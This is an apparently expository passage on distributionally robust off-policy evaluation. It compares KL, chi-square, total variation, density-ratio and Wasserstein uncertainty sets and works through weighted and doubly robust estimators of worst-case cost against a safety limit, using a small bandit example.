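One way to combine the two allowances is to keep the radius at the size of the change we want to guard against and add a margin for sampling error to the estimated worst-case cost. In the small bandit, the estimated worst-case cost over the set was 7%, and a margin of 2.0 percentage points for sampling error in the logs brought it to 9.0%. Wang, Gao and Zha's interval for a changed environment has the same form.

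The other way is to enlarge the radius. If the logged sample lies within $\sigma$ of $P_0$, and $P_1$ lies within $s$ of $P_0$, then $P_1$ lies within $s + \sigma$ of the sample. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) has a bound of this kind, which adds a shift budget to a separate statistical allowance. Under the Wasserstein distance, simple addition can make the radius much larger than necessary, because the distance between a sample of $n$ $d$-dimensional records and its source shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$. For $d = 10$ and 100,000 records, that factor is 0.32, whereas $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.003.

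Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, avoid most of this waste by analysing the worst-case loss directly, without first requiring the whole sample to be close to its source. They show that, with probability $1-\delta$, the worst-case loss at radius $\rho$ around the sample is at least the expected loss in every environment within distance $s$ of $P_0$, provided

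$$s^2 \le \rho(\rho - \rho_n),$$

where $\rho_n$ is of order $\sqrt{(1+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$. Setting $s = 0$ gives $\rho = \rho_n$, a pure sampling radius. With endless data $\rho_n$ vanishes and $\rho = s$, a pure shift radius. In between, covering a shift of 0.20 when $\rho_n$ is 0.05 takes a radius of 0.227, a little less than the sum. The theorem needs smooth losses on a bounded space, so it does not apply as it stands to a cost that jumps from 0 to 1. It also needs a radius below roughly half the critical value at which, for some loss in the class, the worst case becomes the maximum loss.

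For sequential problems, *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) handles the two uncertainties separately. Its algorithm considers the worst model of the logged environment that is plausible given the data, and then the worst environment near that model. The logs must cover the states that a good robust policy would reach in both the logged environment and the perturbed ones, which is a stronger condition than ordinary overlap.

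### The break-even radius

The analyst can ask how large the radius could be before the policy fails, instead of choosing a radius and checking whether the policy passes. The *break-even radius* $\rho^*$ is the radius at which the worst-case cost reaches $\ell$. In the small bandit, the cost reaches the limit at a hard share of 35%, so $\rho^* = 0.25$.

This number depends only on $P_0$, the target policy, the limit and the way of measuring distance, so it can be estimated from logged data. The analyst no longer has to assume that $P_1$ lies within some radius. Someone who knows the deployment site can judge whether its hard share could plausibly exceed 35%, and readers who disagree about that can still use the same analysis. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue that people can more easily name a tolerable loss than a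 plausible size of shift. They compare their approach with sensitivity analysis in causal research. The finding that smoking causes lung cancer was credible partly because an unrecorded factor would have had to be unrealistically strong to explain it away.

To account for sampling error, the analyst can increase the radius until the upper bound $B$ reaches the limit and report that radius, which is about 0.14 with the 100,000 records above. This is a 95% lower confidence bound on $\rho^*$. Trying many radii does not weaken it as long as $B$ never falls as the radius grows, because the reported value can then exceed $\rho^*$ only if $B$ is too low at $\rho^*$ itself, which happens in at most 5% of samples.

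Namkoong and colleagues measure the shift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. When costs follow an exponential distribution and the limit is twice the average cost, the best possible error in estimating the break-even radius shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$. When the limit is four times the average, it shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes about sixteen times the data. Bounded costs avoid this problem. But the divergence is infinite if the new distribution includes outcomes that $P_0$ cannot produce, so the method ignores new kinds of failure. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) allows data points to move as well as change weight. In one toy example, it looks for the smallest combined perturbation that raises a classifier's error rate from 1% to 30%.

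Reporting $\rho^*$ still requires choosing what may change. If only the mix of contexts in the small bandit can change, the break-even divergence is 0.227. If the incident rates can change as well, it is 0.021, about a tenth as much. A break-even radius is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without a description of its set.

### Evaluating a policy and training one

A certificate takes the target policy as given, whereas *robust constrained reinforcement learning* searches for a policy. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that satisfy the constraint in every environment of the set. Their algorithm penalizes violations of the constraint, raises the penalty while the policy violates it, and adjusts the policy to increase reward minus the penalty. The worst environment changes with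 the policy. Earlier methods ignored this when updating the policy, so they had no guarantee of improving it.

The environment that is worst for reward may not be the one that is worst for cost. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, which one can think of as running a machine and servicing it. Running earns reward, and the constraint requires a certain discounted amount of servicing. A request for service fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Output is lowest when requests fail least often, because the machine is then out of use more of the time, while servicing is lowest when requests fail most often. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a servicing requirement of 0.10, the best policy that meets the requirement requests service 42% of the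 time. Its discounted amount of servicing is 0.27 in the environment worst for output, well above the requirement, but exactly 0.10 in the environment worst for servicing. Testing a policy only where its reward is lowest can therefore miss a breach of the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) defines separate worst environments for the reward and the constraint at each update.

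The same example shows that replacing the constraint with a weighted penalty can fail to find the best permitted policy. Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 between the true optimum and the value found by optimising over penalty weights. But they compute it for a requirement of 1, which no policy can meet, since by their own formulas the most any policy can guarantee is 0.22. With an attainable requirement of 0.10, the true optimum is 1.727 and the penalty-based value is 1.755, a gap of only 0.028.

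Their own algorithm reduces the violation when the policy breaks the constraint, improves the reward otherwise, and keeps the best policy found so far, so it needs no Lagrange multipliers. In a gridworld it learned a longer, safer route, while a non-robust method took the shortest route and risked breaking the limit on slippery ground. The guarantee allows the policy to violate the constraint by up to a tolerance that grows with the diameter of the uncertainty set, so the policy still needs its own certificate. The researchers added the diameter term after public review exposed an error in their proof.

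The certificate must also account for the search over policies. Suppose training produces 20 policies that all break the limit in the worst case, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The analyst can prevent this by using a bound that holds for all candidates at once, as Azizian and colleagues prove for a whole class of losses, or by testing the final policy on logs that the search never used.

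## Ways to measure how far an environment has moved

The break-even radius of 0.25 in the small bandit was easy to interpret because only the share of hard contexts could change. An operator who doesn't know which part of the environment will change has to measure the distance between whole distributions.

Let $P_0$ now describe a complete decision by the target policy in the logged environment: the context, the action and the cost $C$. Take it as known for now, since estimating it from another policy's logs is a separate problem. For another environment $P$, let $r$ be the *density ratio*, the probability of an outcome under $P$ divided by its probability under $P_0$. If $P$ has no outcomes that $P_0$ lacks, then

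$$E_P[C] = E_0[rC], \qquad r \ge 0, \qquad E_0[r] = 1.$$

We can limit the ratio $r$ directly, or by bounding the total variation, the chi-square divergence or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A bound on the Wasserstein distance instead limits how far probability moves from one outcome to another.

### Total variation and chi-square

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. With a radius $\rho$, the adversary can take probability $\rho$ from the cheapest outcomes and give it to the most expensive one. The worst-case mean is therefore

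$$\rho\, c_{\max} + (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(C),$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost and $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\tau}$, the *conditional value at risk*, is the average cost over the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. For a cost of 0 or 1 this is just the logged rate plus $\rho$, so the small bandit goes from 5% to its limit of 10% at a radius of 0.05. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, connect this set with a model from robust statistics in which a fraction of the records comes from an arbitrary other source. An operator can therefore think of $\rho$ as the share of decisions that might go differently from anything in the logs.

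The *chi-square divergence* is $E_0[(r-1)^2]$, the variance of the density ratio. Write $\mu$ for the logged mean cost and $\sigma^2$ for its variance. Because $r-1$ averages to zero, the increase in cost is

$$E_P[C] - \mu = E_0[(r-1)(C-\mu)] \le \sqrt{\rho\,\sigma^2},$$

where the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The worst-case mean is thus at most $\mu + \sqrt{\rho\,\sigma^2}$. To reach this value, the adversary needs $r = 1 + \sqrt{\rho}\,(C-\mu)/\sigma$, which becomes negative for cheap outcomes if the radius is too large. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) accordingly shows that the formula is exact only when the costs vary enough.

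Suppose costs of 0, 0.5 and 1 have probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%. At $\rho = 0.2$ the worst case gives the cost of 0 no weight, and at any larger radius the formula is too high. At $\rho = 0.8$ it gives 0.70, but the true worst case is 0.679. This error is safe for a cost limit, because the formula can only overstate the cost. *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (2026) handles the reverse problem, finding the lowest possible mean, by giving some outcomes zero probability and solving the same problem on the rest with an adjusted radius. If every cost is 0 or 1, the formula is exact until the worst-case rate reaches 100%. The small bandit has a variance of 0.0475, so its break-even radius is $0.05^2/0.0475$, about 0.053.

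### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of $P$ from $P_0$ is $D(P\,\|\,P_0) = E_P[\log r]$. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The worst case over all distributions within a radius $\rho$ looks like a search over infinitely many unknowns, but it reduces to a search over one number:

$$\bar C(\rho) = \min_{\alpha > 0}\; \Big\{ \alpha \log E_0\big[e^{C/\alpha}\big] + \alpha\rho \Big\}.$$

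To derive this, pick any $\alpha > 0$ and multiply the logged probability of each outcome by $e^{C/\alpha}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Call the result $P_\alpha$. It favours expensive outcomes, and more strongly the smaller $\alpha$ is. A KL divergence is never negative, so for any $P$ in the set

$$0 \le D(P\,\|\,P_\alpha) = D(P\,\|\,P_0) - \frac{E_P[C]}{\alpha} + \log E_0\big[e^{C/\alpha}\big].$$

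Moving the expected cost to the other side and using $D(P\,\|\,P_0) \le \rho$ gives

$$E_P[C] \le \alpha \log E_0\big[e^{C/\alpha}\big] + \alpha\rho .$$

This holds for every $\alpha$, so a search that stops early still gives a valid upper bound, only a looser one.

It remains to show that some environment reaches the minimum. If $P = P_\alpha$, the divergence on the left of the first inequality is zero, so that step holds with equality. The other step does too if $D(P_\alpha\,\|\,P_0) = \rho$. As $\alpha$ falls towards 0, the divergence of $P_\alpha$ from $P_0$ rises steadily from 0 to $\log(1/p_{\max})$, where $p_{\max}$ is the logged probability of the largest cost, so a suitable $\alpha$ exists for every radius below that value. In the small bandit the value is $\log 20$, or about 3 nats, and the worst-case rate is 100% at that radius and above.

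Blanchet and colleagues prove the version for rewards, in which the worst case favours low rewards, and find the best $\alpha$ by Newton's method. In the small bandit the worst-case rate reaches 10% at

$$\rho = 0.10 \log\frac{0.10}{0.05} + 0.90 \log\frac{0.90}{0.95} \approx 0.021 \text{ nats},$$

with $\alpha$ about 1.34.

### A bound on the density ratio

An operator can also limit the ratio directly, by requiring $1/\Lambda \le r \le \Lambda$ for some $\Lambda \ge 1$. With $\Lambda = 2$, no outcome becomes more than twice as likely or less than half as likely. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, apply this bound to next-state probabilities, extending a model that researchers on causal inference use for unrecorded factors. For the cost of a single decision, the worst-case mean is

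$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\,E_0[C] + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\Lambda}\Big)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/(1+\Lambda)}(C).$$

The formula comes from splitting the ratio into a part that the adversary can't touch and a part that it controls:

$$r = \frac{1}{\Lambda} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\Lambda}\Big) W .$$

Since $r$ averages to 1, so does $W$. The lower limit on $r$ means that $W \ge 0$, and the upper limit means that

$$W \le \frac{\Lambda - 1/\Lambda}{1 - 1/\Lambda} = 1 + \Lambda .$$

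The untouched part contributes $E_0[C]/\Lambda$. To maximize the cost of the rest, the adversary sets $W$ to its maximum of $1+\Lambda$ on the highest-cost outcomes and to zero elsewhere. Because $W$ must average 1, those outcomes have a total probability of $1/(1+\Lambda)$, and their average cost is the CVaR in the formula.

With $\Lambda = 2$, the small bandit's CVaR covers the worst third of outcomes. The 5% of decisions that end in an incident all fall in that third, so the CVaR is 15%. The worst-case mean is half of 5% plus half of 15%, or 10%, which is exactly the limit. In general, the worst-case mean here is $0.05\Lambda$ for $\Lambda$ up to 19.

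### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance requires a distance $d(z,z')$ between any two outcomes, which the analyst has to choose. Its worst case also reduces to a search over one number:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big\{ \lambda\rho + E_0\Big[\max_{z'}\big(c(z') - \lambda\, d(z,z')\big)\Big] \Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ acts as a price per unit of distance, and the adversary moves each logged outcome $z$ to wherever the cost minus the price of getting there is highest. Suppose the cost never changes by more than $K$ per unit of distance, in which case $K$ is a *Lipschitz constant* of the cost. At a price of $K$ no move is worth making, so the inner maximum is simply $c(z)$ and the whole expression becomes

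$$E_0[C] + K\rho .$$

The worst-case mean is at most this value, and Kuhn and colleagues list several prediction problems in which it is exact.

For example, if easy and hard contexts are a distance $D$ apart and their incident rates stay at 3% and 23%, the Lipschitz constant $K$ is $0.20/D$ and the break-even radius is $0.25D$. This is the earlier result for a changed mix of contexts, expressed in different units. If the shift can also change whether an incident occurs, and decisions with and without an incident are a distance $d$ apart, the radius is $0.05d$. The formula is of little use when two nearly identical outcomes have very different costs, because $K$ is then huge.

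### Why the radii cannot be compared

| Set | Worst-case incident rate, starting from 5% | Radius for 10% | Radius for 20% | Radius that includes a surge in a rare context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $0.05 + \rho$ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Density ratio | $0.05\Lambda$ | 2 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Chi-square | $0.05 + 0.218\sqrt{\rho}$ | 0.053 | 0.47 | 10 |
| KL | one-variable minimum | 0.021 nats | 0.14 nats | 0.059 nats |
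| Wasserstein | $0.05 + \rho/d$ | $0.05d$ | $0.15d$ | depends on the distance to that context |

The break-even radii of 0.05, 2, 0.053 and 0.021 describe the same environment on different measures. Every kind of incident is twice as likely there as in the logs, and every other outcome is about 5% less likely. The share of hard contexts rises only from 10% to 11.9%, while the incident rate rises from 3% to 6.1% in easy contexts and from 23% to 38.7% in hard ones. A policy with a KL break-even radius of 0.021 is therefore no more fragile than one with a total variation radius of 0.05.

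No fixed factor converts one measure into another either. The similar values for total variation and chi-square at 10% are a coincidence. For the rate to reach 20% instead of 10%, it must increase three times as much, which multiplies the total variation radius by three, the chi-square radius by nine and the KL radius by almost seven.

The measures can disagree about which of two environments is further from the logs. Suppose one kind of context made up one in 100,000 logged decisions but makes up 1% of decisions in deployment, where it always ends in an incident. The overall incident rate rises only to 5.95%. This environment is one-fifth as far from the logs as the one with a 10% rate by total variation, but almost three times as far by KL divergence and about 190 times as far by chi-square.

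Inequalities relate the measures, but converting between them gives much looser bounds. Pinsker's inequality implies that every environment within a KL radius of $\rho$ is also within a total variation radius of $\sqrt{\rho/2}$. A KL radius of 0.021 nats becomes a total variation radius of about 0.10, where the worst-case rate is 15%, so an operator who converted the KL certificate this way would reject a policy that had passed under KL.

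### What each set leaves out

If the rare context had never appeared in the logs, the KL and chi-square distances would be infinite. An outcome with logged probability $p$ and deployment probability $q$ adds roughly $q\log(q/p)$ to the KL divergence and $q^2/p$ to the chi-square divergence. Both terms grow without limit as $p$ goes to zero, whereas the contribution to total variation approaches $q/2$. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) calls the appearance of outcomes that had zero probability in the logs "popping" and the disappearance of logged outcomes "suppressing". Total variation allows both, but KL allows only suppressing.

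A bound on the density ratio allows neither. Every logged outcome keeps at least $1/\Lambda$ of its probability, so the small bandit's worst-case rate is 95% at $\Lambda = 19$ and stays below 100% however large $\Lambda$ is.

Total variation allows new outcomes but ignores how different they are from the logged ones. If the set includes outcomes absent from the logs, the adversary moves its whole share $\rho$ to the highest-cost outcome the analyst considers possible. Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature avoids this by restricting the set to logged outcomes. A Wasserstein set also allows new outcomes, but moving probability to an outcome far from the logged ones uses up more of the radius. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compares the Wasserstein set with one based on the reversed KL divergence, which also allows new outcomes.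 In its numerical test, the reversed-KL worst-case distribution broke up into disconnected pieces, while the Wasserstein one looked more realistic.

### The case against KL sets, and a reply

Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, argue that KL sets poorly describe how real environments change. In their first example, two groups of patients differ only at ages 55 and 60. The KL divergence between them is infinite because the groups don't cover the same ages, even though a doctor would hardly notice the difference. The same problem makes it hard to estimate a radius. If an analyst splits the logs in two and measures the KL divergence between the halves, the result can be infinite when a context appears in only one half.

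They also object that KL divergence ignores geometry. Two of their artificial populations have the same divergence from the logged population, 0.21, although one has fewer high-risk patients and the other closely resembles it. This matters less for a certificate than it may seem, because adding a harmless environment to the set does not raise the worst case. Wasserstein distance doesn't measure harm either, since it puts the population with fewer high-risk patients further from the logged one (2.07) than the similar population (1.42).

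A numerical comparison in Shen and colleagues' appendix is stronger evidence. Outcomes lie between 0 and 10, and the cost is the square of the outcome. They made each set just large enough to include the test distribution, whose true expected cost was 35.58. The worst-case cost was 49.84 over the KL set and 43.36 over the Wasserstein set, so a cost limit of 45 would have been certified only with the Wasserstein set. When they raised the largest outcome from 10 to 12 and kept its probability the same, the worst-case cost rose to 53.07 over the KL set but only to 43.72 over the Wasserstein set.

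Shen and colleagues treat the moved point as an outlier and consider the Wasserstein figure's stability an advantage. They are right if the point is a recording error. But an operator with a cost limit may care most about rare, high-cost events, and then the KL set's sensitivity to them is an advantage.

The argument about new contexts is weaker in the setting where Shen and colleagues prove their guarantee. Their bound on sampling error assumes a finite, known list of contexts, each with at least some minimum probability in the logs. No deployment context can then be new, so the KL divergence between context distributions is always finite. New outcomes can still appear after an action, but the analyst must already know their costs or assign them the maximum. A Wasserstein set can include a patient unlike any in the logs, but it doesn't determine the cost of treating that patient.

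The infinite divergence between two halves of the logs is also a property of the samples. A context missing from a few thousand records may still have positive probability in $P_0$, and the KL dual concerns $P_0$. Grouping similar contexts often removes the problem, but this assumes that patients within a group cost about the same. Shen and colleagues grouped contexts in their main experiment.

That experiment used data on 19,435 patients from the International Stroke Trial. The cost was the number of complications within 14 days, plus three if the patient died. To create a shift, the researchers removed from the training data half of the patients who were not fully conscious. A policy that assigned treatment at random had an average cost of 0.28 in the training data and 0.38 in the test data. The KL method gave limits of 0.30 at a radius of 0.01, 0.374 at 0.1 and 0.74 at 1.0, so the limits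 at the two smaller radii were below the test cost. Two versions of the Wasserstein method gave limits of 0.53 and 0.59 at their smallest radius, 0.03, and higher limits at larger radii.

These results don't show that the KL set has the wrong shape. A KL radius slightly above 0.1 would have covered the test cost and still given a much lower bound than 0.53. Removing half of one group changes the population by at most 0.06 nats, whatever the group's size, so if the original split into training and test data was random, a KL set of radius 0.1 around the training population already contained the test population. In that case, the shortfall of 0.006 more likely came from sampling noise or errors in the estimated costs.

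The Wasserstein method requires someone to decide how many years' difference in age counts as much as the difference between full consciousness and coma. Changing a scale from years to decades changes the radius, and changing the relative weights of two features changes which environments are in the set. The choice is easiest to defend when there is one natural scale and the cost varies smoothly along it.

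Where there is no such scale, an operator can keep a KL set for logged outcomes and assign new outcomes the maximum cost of 1, as with uncovered contexts under covariate shift. If at most a share $u$ of deployment decisions have new outcomes, the expected cost is at most $(1-u)\,\bar C(\rho) + u$. With a KL radius of 0.01 nats, the small bandit's worst-case rate is 8.4%, so about 1.8% of decisions can have new outcomes while the bound stays within the cost limit.

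## Estimating worst-case cost in one-step decisions

The KL formula for the worst-case cost requires the distribution of the target policy's costs in the logged environment. An operator has only the costs that followed the behaviour policy's actions, so they have to estimate the worst-case cost from weighted records. Blanchet and colleagues showed how to do this for a contextual bandit with a known behaviour policy. Their method gives a lower bound on reward. If costs lie between 0 and $M$, we can define reward as $M$ minus cost, which turns their bound into the upper bound on cost used here.

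### Putting the weights into the worst-case formula

The worst-case cost at a KL radius $\rho$ is the minimum over $\alpha$ of $\alpha \log E_0[e^{C/\alpha}] + \alpha\rho$. The only unknown in it is the expectation. That is the ordinary mean of a transformed cost, so importance weighting can estimate it. With $w_i = \pi(a_i \mid x_i)/\pi_b(a_i \mid x_i)$, let

$$\hat W(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e^{c_i/\alpha}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \hat C(\rho) = \min_{\alpha>0}\big\{\alpha \log \hat W(\alpha) + \alpha\rho\big\}.$$

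The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the weight of each record.
2. Divide the weights by their sum.
3. Pick a starting value of $\alpha$ and compute $\hat W(\alpha)$, along with the slope and curvature of the expression in braces.
4. Move $\alpha$ by the slope divided by the curvature (Newton's method), and repeat until it settles.

The expression is convex in $\alpha$, so it has no false minima.

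Suppose the behaviour policy in the small bandit took the target policy's action one time in five, regardless of context. Of 10,000 records, about 2,000 get a weight of 5 and the rest get 0. If 100 of those 2,000 ended in an incident, $\hat W(\alpha) = 0.95 + 0.05\,e^{1/\alpha}$. At a radius of 0.01 nats, the minimum is at $\alpha \approx 1.82$, and the estimated worst-case incident rate is 8.4%.

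### Why the weights must be normalised

The weights average 1 over many samples, but in any one sample their average $S$ will be slightly off. In ordinary off-policy evaluation this is a minor nuisance. In the worst-case formula it can be fatal, because without the division in step 2 the expression becomes

$$\alpha \log\big(S\,\hat W(\alpha)\big) + \alpha\rho = \alpha \log \hat W(\alpha) + \alpha(\rho + \log S).$$

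Leaving the weights unnormalised therefore changes the radius from $\rho$ to $\rho + \log S$. If $S$ is 0.98, the radius shrinks by 0.02 nats, so a radius of 0.01 becomes negative. The expression then falls without limit as $\alpha$ grows, so the estimated worst-case cost is minus infinity and any policy would pass.

*Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, Mao and colleagues, 2022) reports this failure in its experiments and proves when it happens. In the small bandit with a radius of 0.01, the average weight is low enough to cause the failure in about 31% of samples of 10,000 records and about 6% of samples of 100,000 records.

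Normalising doesn't correct for a lack of overlap. If the target policy takes actions that never appear in the logs, the normalised estimate in effect assigns them the same costs as the logged actions. An average weight far below 1 may be a sign of this, so it is worth checking the average before dividing by it.

The weights also have to stay outside the exponential. Blanchet and colleagues mention a rival estimator that averages $e^{w_i c_i/\alpha}$ and point out that it doesn't converge to the worst-case value. With unlimited data from the small bandit, it would give 13.5% at a radius of 0.01, not 8.4%, because it lets the adversary change how often the behaviour policy took each action, as well as the environment. This error is conservative for a cost limit, since giving the adversary a larger set to choose from can only raise the worst case.

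### An interval for the worst case

Blanchet and colleagues prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples. If the target policy picks one action $\pi(x)$ in each context, the variance is $\sigma^2/n$, with

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\alpha^2}{W^2}\, E_0\!\left[\frac{\big(e^{C/\alpha} - W\big)^2}{\pi_b(\pi(x) \mid x)}\right], \qquad W = E_0\big[e^{C/\alpha}\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the minimising value. An analyst plugs in estimates and adds 1.645 standard errors to get an approximate 95% upper confidence bound.

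When every cost is 0 or 1, this standard error equals the ordinary incident rate's standard error multiplied by a factor that grows with the radius. The table gives values for the small bandit when the estimated logged rate is exactly 5%.

| KL radius | Estimated worst-case rate | Factor on the standard error | 95% bound, 10,000 records | 95% bound, 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 1.00 | 5.8% | 5.3% |
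| 0.01 | 8.4% | 1.29 | 9.4% | 8.7% |
| 0.021 | 10.0% | 1.41 | 11.1% | 10.4% |
| 0.14 | 20.0% | 2.03 | 21.6% | 20.5% |

With 10,000 records, the operator can certify the 10% limit at a radius of 0.01. The largest radius that passes is about 0.013, while the true break-even radius is 0.021. More records would close this gap but would barely change the rows where the worst case itself is above the limit.

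The bound is much tighter than the one from Hoeffding's inequality, which gave 11.1% with 10,000 records and no shift. Part of the difference is a real improvement, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how rarely incidents occur. But the normal approximation, unlike Hoeffding's inequality, doesn't hold at every sample size.

### What the synthetic experiments measured

Blanchet and colleagues tested their method mainly on learning policies. The larger of their two artificial problems had three actions and contexts with five features, two of which mattered. Rewards were normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4. The behaviour policy chose the best action in each region most often but took every action at least a quarter of the time. The researchers used these logs to learn a robust linear policy with a radius of 0.2, an ordinary linear policy, and a policy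 from POEM, an earlier method that isn't robust to a changed environment. They then estimated each policy's worst-case reward on 2,500 new cases and repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

With 500 training records, the average worst-case reward was 0.0998 for the robust policy, 0.0852 for the ordinary one and 0.0621 for POEM. With 2,500 records, the figures were 0.1170, 0.1135 and 0.1057, so the robust policy's lead over the ordinary one fell from 17% to 3%. It stayed ahead when the test radius differed from the training radius, across values from 0.02 to 0.4. In both artificial problems, the robust policy tended to choose actions with less variable rewards. This is expected because, for a small radius, the KL worst case is roughly the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

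A second measure is more relevant to certificates. The researchers took 100 test sets, perturbed each one at random to a KL distance of 0.2, and recorded the lowest average reward among the 100. For the robust policy trained on 2,500 records, this was 0.2460, more than twice the worst-case value of 0.1170 at the same distance. An environment picked at random at this distance is therefore usually much milder than the worst one. This is only weak reassurance, because random changes to many separate cases probably largely cancel out, whereas a real change, such as a new patient group, tends to push many cases in the same direction.

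These experiments use the worst-case estimator to make their measurements, so they don't show how often its confidence interval contains the true worst case. Their rewards are also normally distributed and therefore unbounded, while the theorem assumes bounded rewards.

### When the behaviour policy is unknown

A hospital whose logs come from doctors' decisions has to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities. It must also assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors avoided a drug for patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, any estimate of the behaviour policy from the records will be wrong.

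Even with complete records, errors in the estimated probabilities make the weights wrong. Suppose the doctors took the target policy's action in 20% of easy cases but only 10% of hard ones, and the analyst fits a single probability to all cases. Hard cases then make up 5.3% of the weighted records instead of 10%. The estimated incident rate is 4.1% instead of 5%, and the worst case at a radius of 0.01 is 7.1% instead of 8.4%. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error, no matter how many logs there are.

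A flexible machine-learning model avoids such a crude mistake, but its error shrinks slowly. With 10,000 records, an error that falls like $n^{-1/4}$ is on the order of 0.1, while sampling error, which falls like $n^{-1/2}$, is on the order of 0.01. If the weights carry the model's full error into the estimate, the interval is far too narrow.

The usual fix is again a doubly robust estimate, in which only the product of the errors in the two fitted models matters. For a fixed $\alpha$, this works unchanged with $e^{c/\alpha}$ in place of the cost. But the right $\alpha$ is unknown, and each of the infinitely many candidate values needs its own regression of $e^{c/\alpha}$ on context and action. Kallus and colleagues call this a *continuum* of regressions.

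When every cost is 0 or 1, one model of the incident probability $p(x,a)$ is enough for all values of $\alpha$, because the regression for any $\alpha$ is $1 + p(x,a)\,(e^{1/\alpha}-1)$. This shortcut does not work for costs such as days in hospital.

### Fitting the regressions at one value

Kallus and colleagues avoid the continuum by *localisation*, which means fitting the regressions only at a rough first guess of $\alpha$. Written for costs, the best $\alpha$ satisfies

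$$\log W_0(\alpha) - \frac{W_1(\alpha)}{\alpha\, W_0(\alpha)} + \rho = 0, \qquad W_j(\alpha) = E_0\big[C^j e^{C/\alpha}\big].$$

So there are two means to estimate, $W_0$ and $W_1$, and each needs one regression. With cross-fitting, the analyst does the following for each fold, using the data outside it:

1. Fit the behaviour policy $\hat\pi_b$.
2. Use half of the data to get a first guess $\alpha_0$, for example from the weighted estimator.
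3. Use the other half to fit $\hat f_0$ and $\hat f_1$, which predict $e^{c/\alpha_0}$ and $c\,e^{c/\alpha_0}$ from context and action.

The doubly robust estimates of the two means, averaged over the records of all folds, are then

$$\hat W_j(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat f_j(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_b(a_i \mid x_i)}\Big(c_i^{\,j} e^{c_i/\alpha} - \hat f_j(x_i,a_i)\Big)\right].$$

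The analyst solves the equation for $\alpha$ using these estimates and substitutes the solution into $\alpha \log \hat W_0(\alpha) + \alpha\rho$. During the search, $\alpha$ varies in the observed terms but stays fixed at the first guess, $\alpha_0$, in the regressions. This mismatch does little harm because correct weights cancel prediction errors on average, so a poor first guess matters only to the extent that the weights are also wrong.

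The theorem requires the error in $\hat\pi_b$, multiplied by the sum of the errors in the regressions and in $\alpha_0$, to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. If the first guess $\alpha_0$ comes from the weighted estimator, the error in $\hat\pi_b$ carries over to it. The condition then holds if $\hat\pi_b$ converges faster than $n^{-1/4}$ and the regressions converge at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$. The analyst can also rerun the procedure from the improved $\alpha$, which makes a first guess that converges slowly less harmful.

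The theorem allows for slow learning of the behaviour policy but not for a wrong model of it, so its guarantee is narrower than the usual one, in which one correct model is enough. If the model of the behaviour policy is wrong, its error never vanishes, and the condition would then require a first guess of $\alpha$ whose error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which data of this size can't generally provide.

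Under these conditions, no well-behaved estimator has lower variance in large samples than this one, even when the behaviour policy is known. How much the variance falls compared with weighting depends on how well the context predicts the cost. It falls by only 6% in the small bandit, where most incidents are unpredictable even after separating easy and hard cases.

Kallus and colleagues compared the weighting and doubly robust estimators in a simulation with contexts spread evenly over a square, five actions, and normally distributed rewards. The target policy had the same form as the behaviour policy but chose more evenly among the actions. They used radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 nats and repeated each run 30 times. With enough data, the doubly robust estimator had the lower mean squared error in every setting. From about 10,000 records, its version with an estimated behaviour policy was competitive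 with the estimators that used the true probabilities. The doubly robust estimator could be less stable than weighting when there were few records, the behaviour policy was unknown and the radius was large. They normalised the weights in their own estimator too, because this helped in small samples.

These radii are large for a cost limit, because the small bandit's worst-case rate is already 17% at 0.1 nats. An operator with a few thousand records and an unknown behaviour policy should probably compute both estimates and treat a large difference between them as a reason not to certify.

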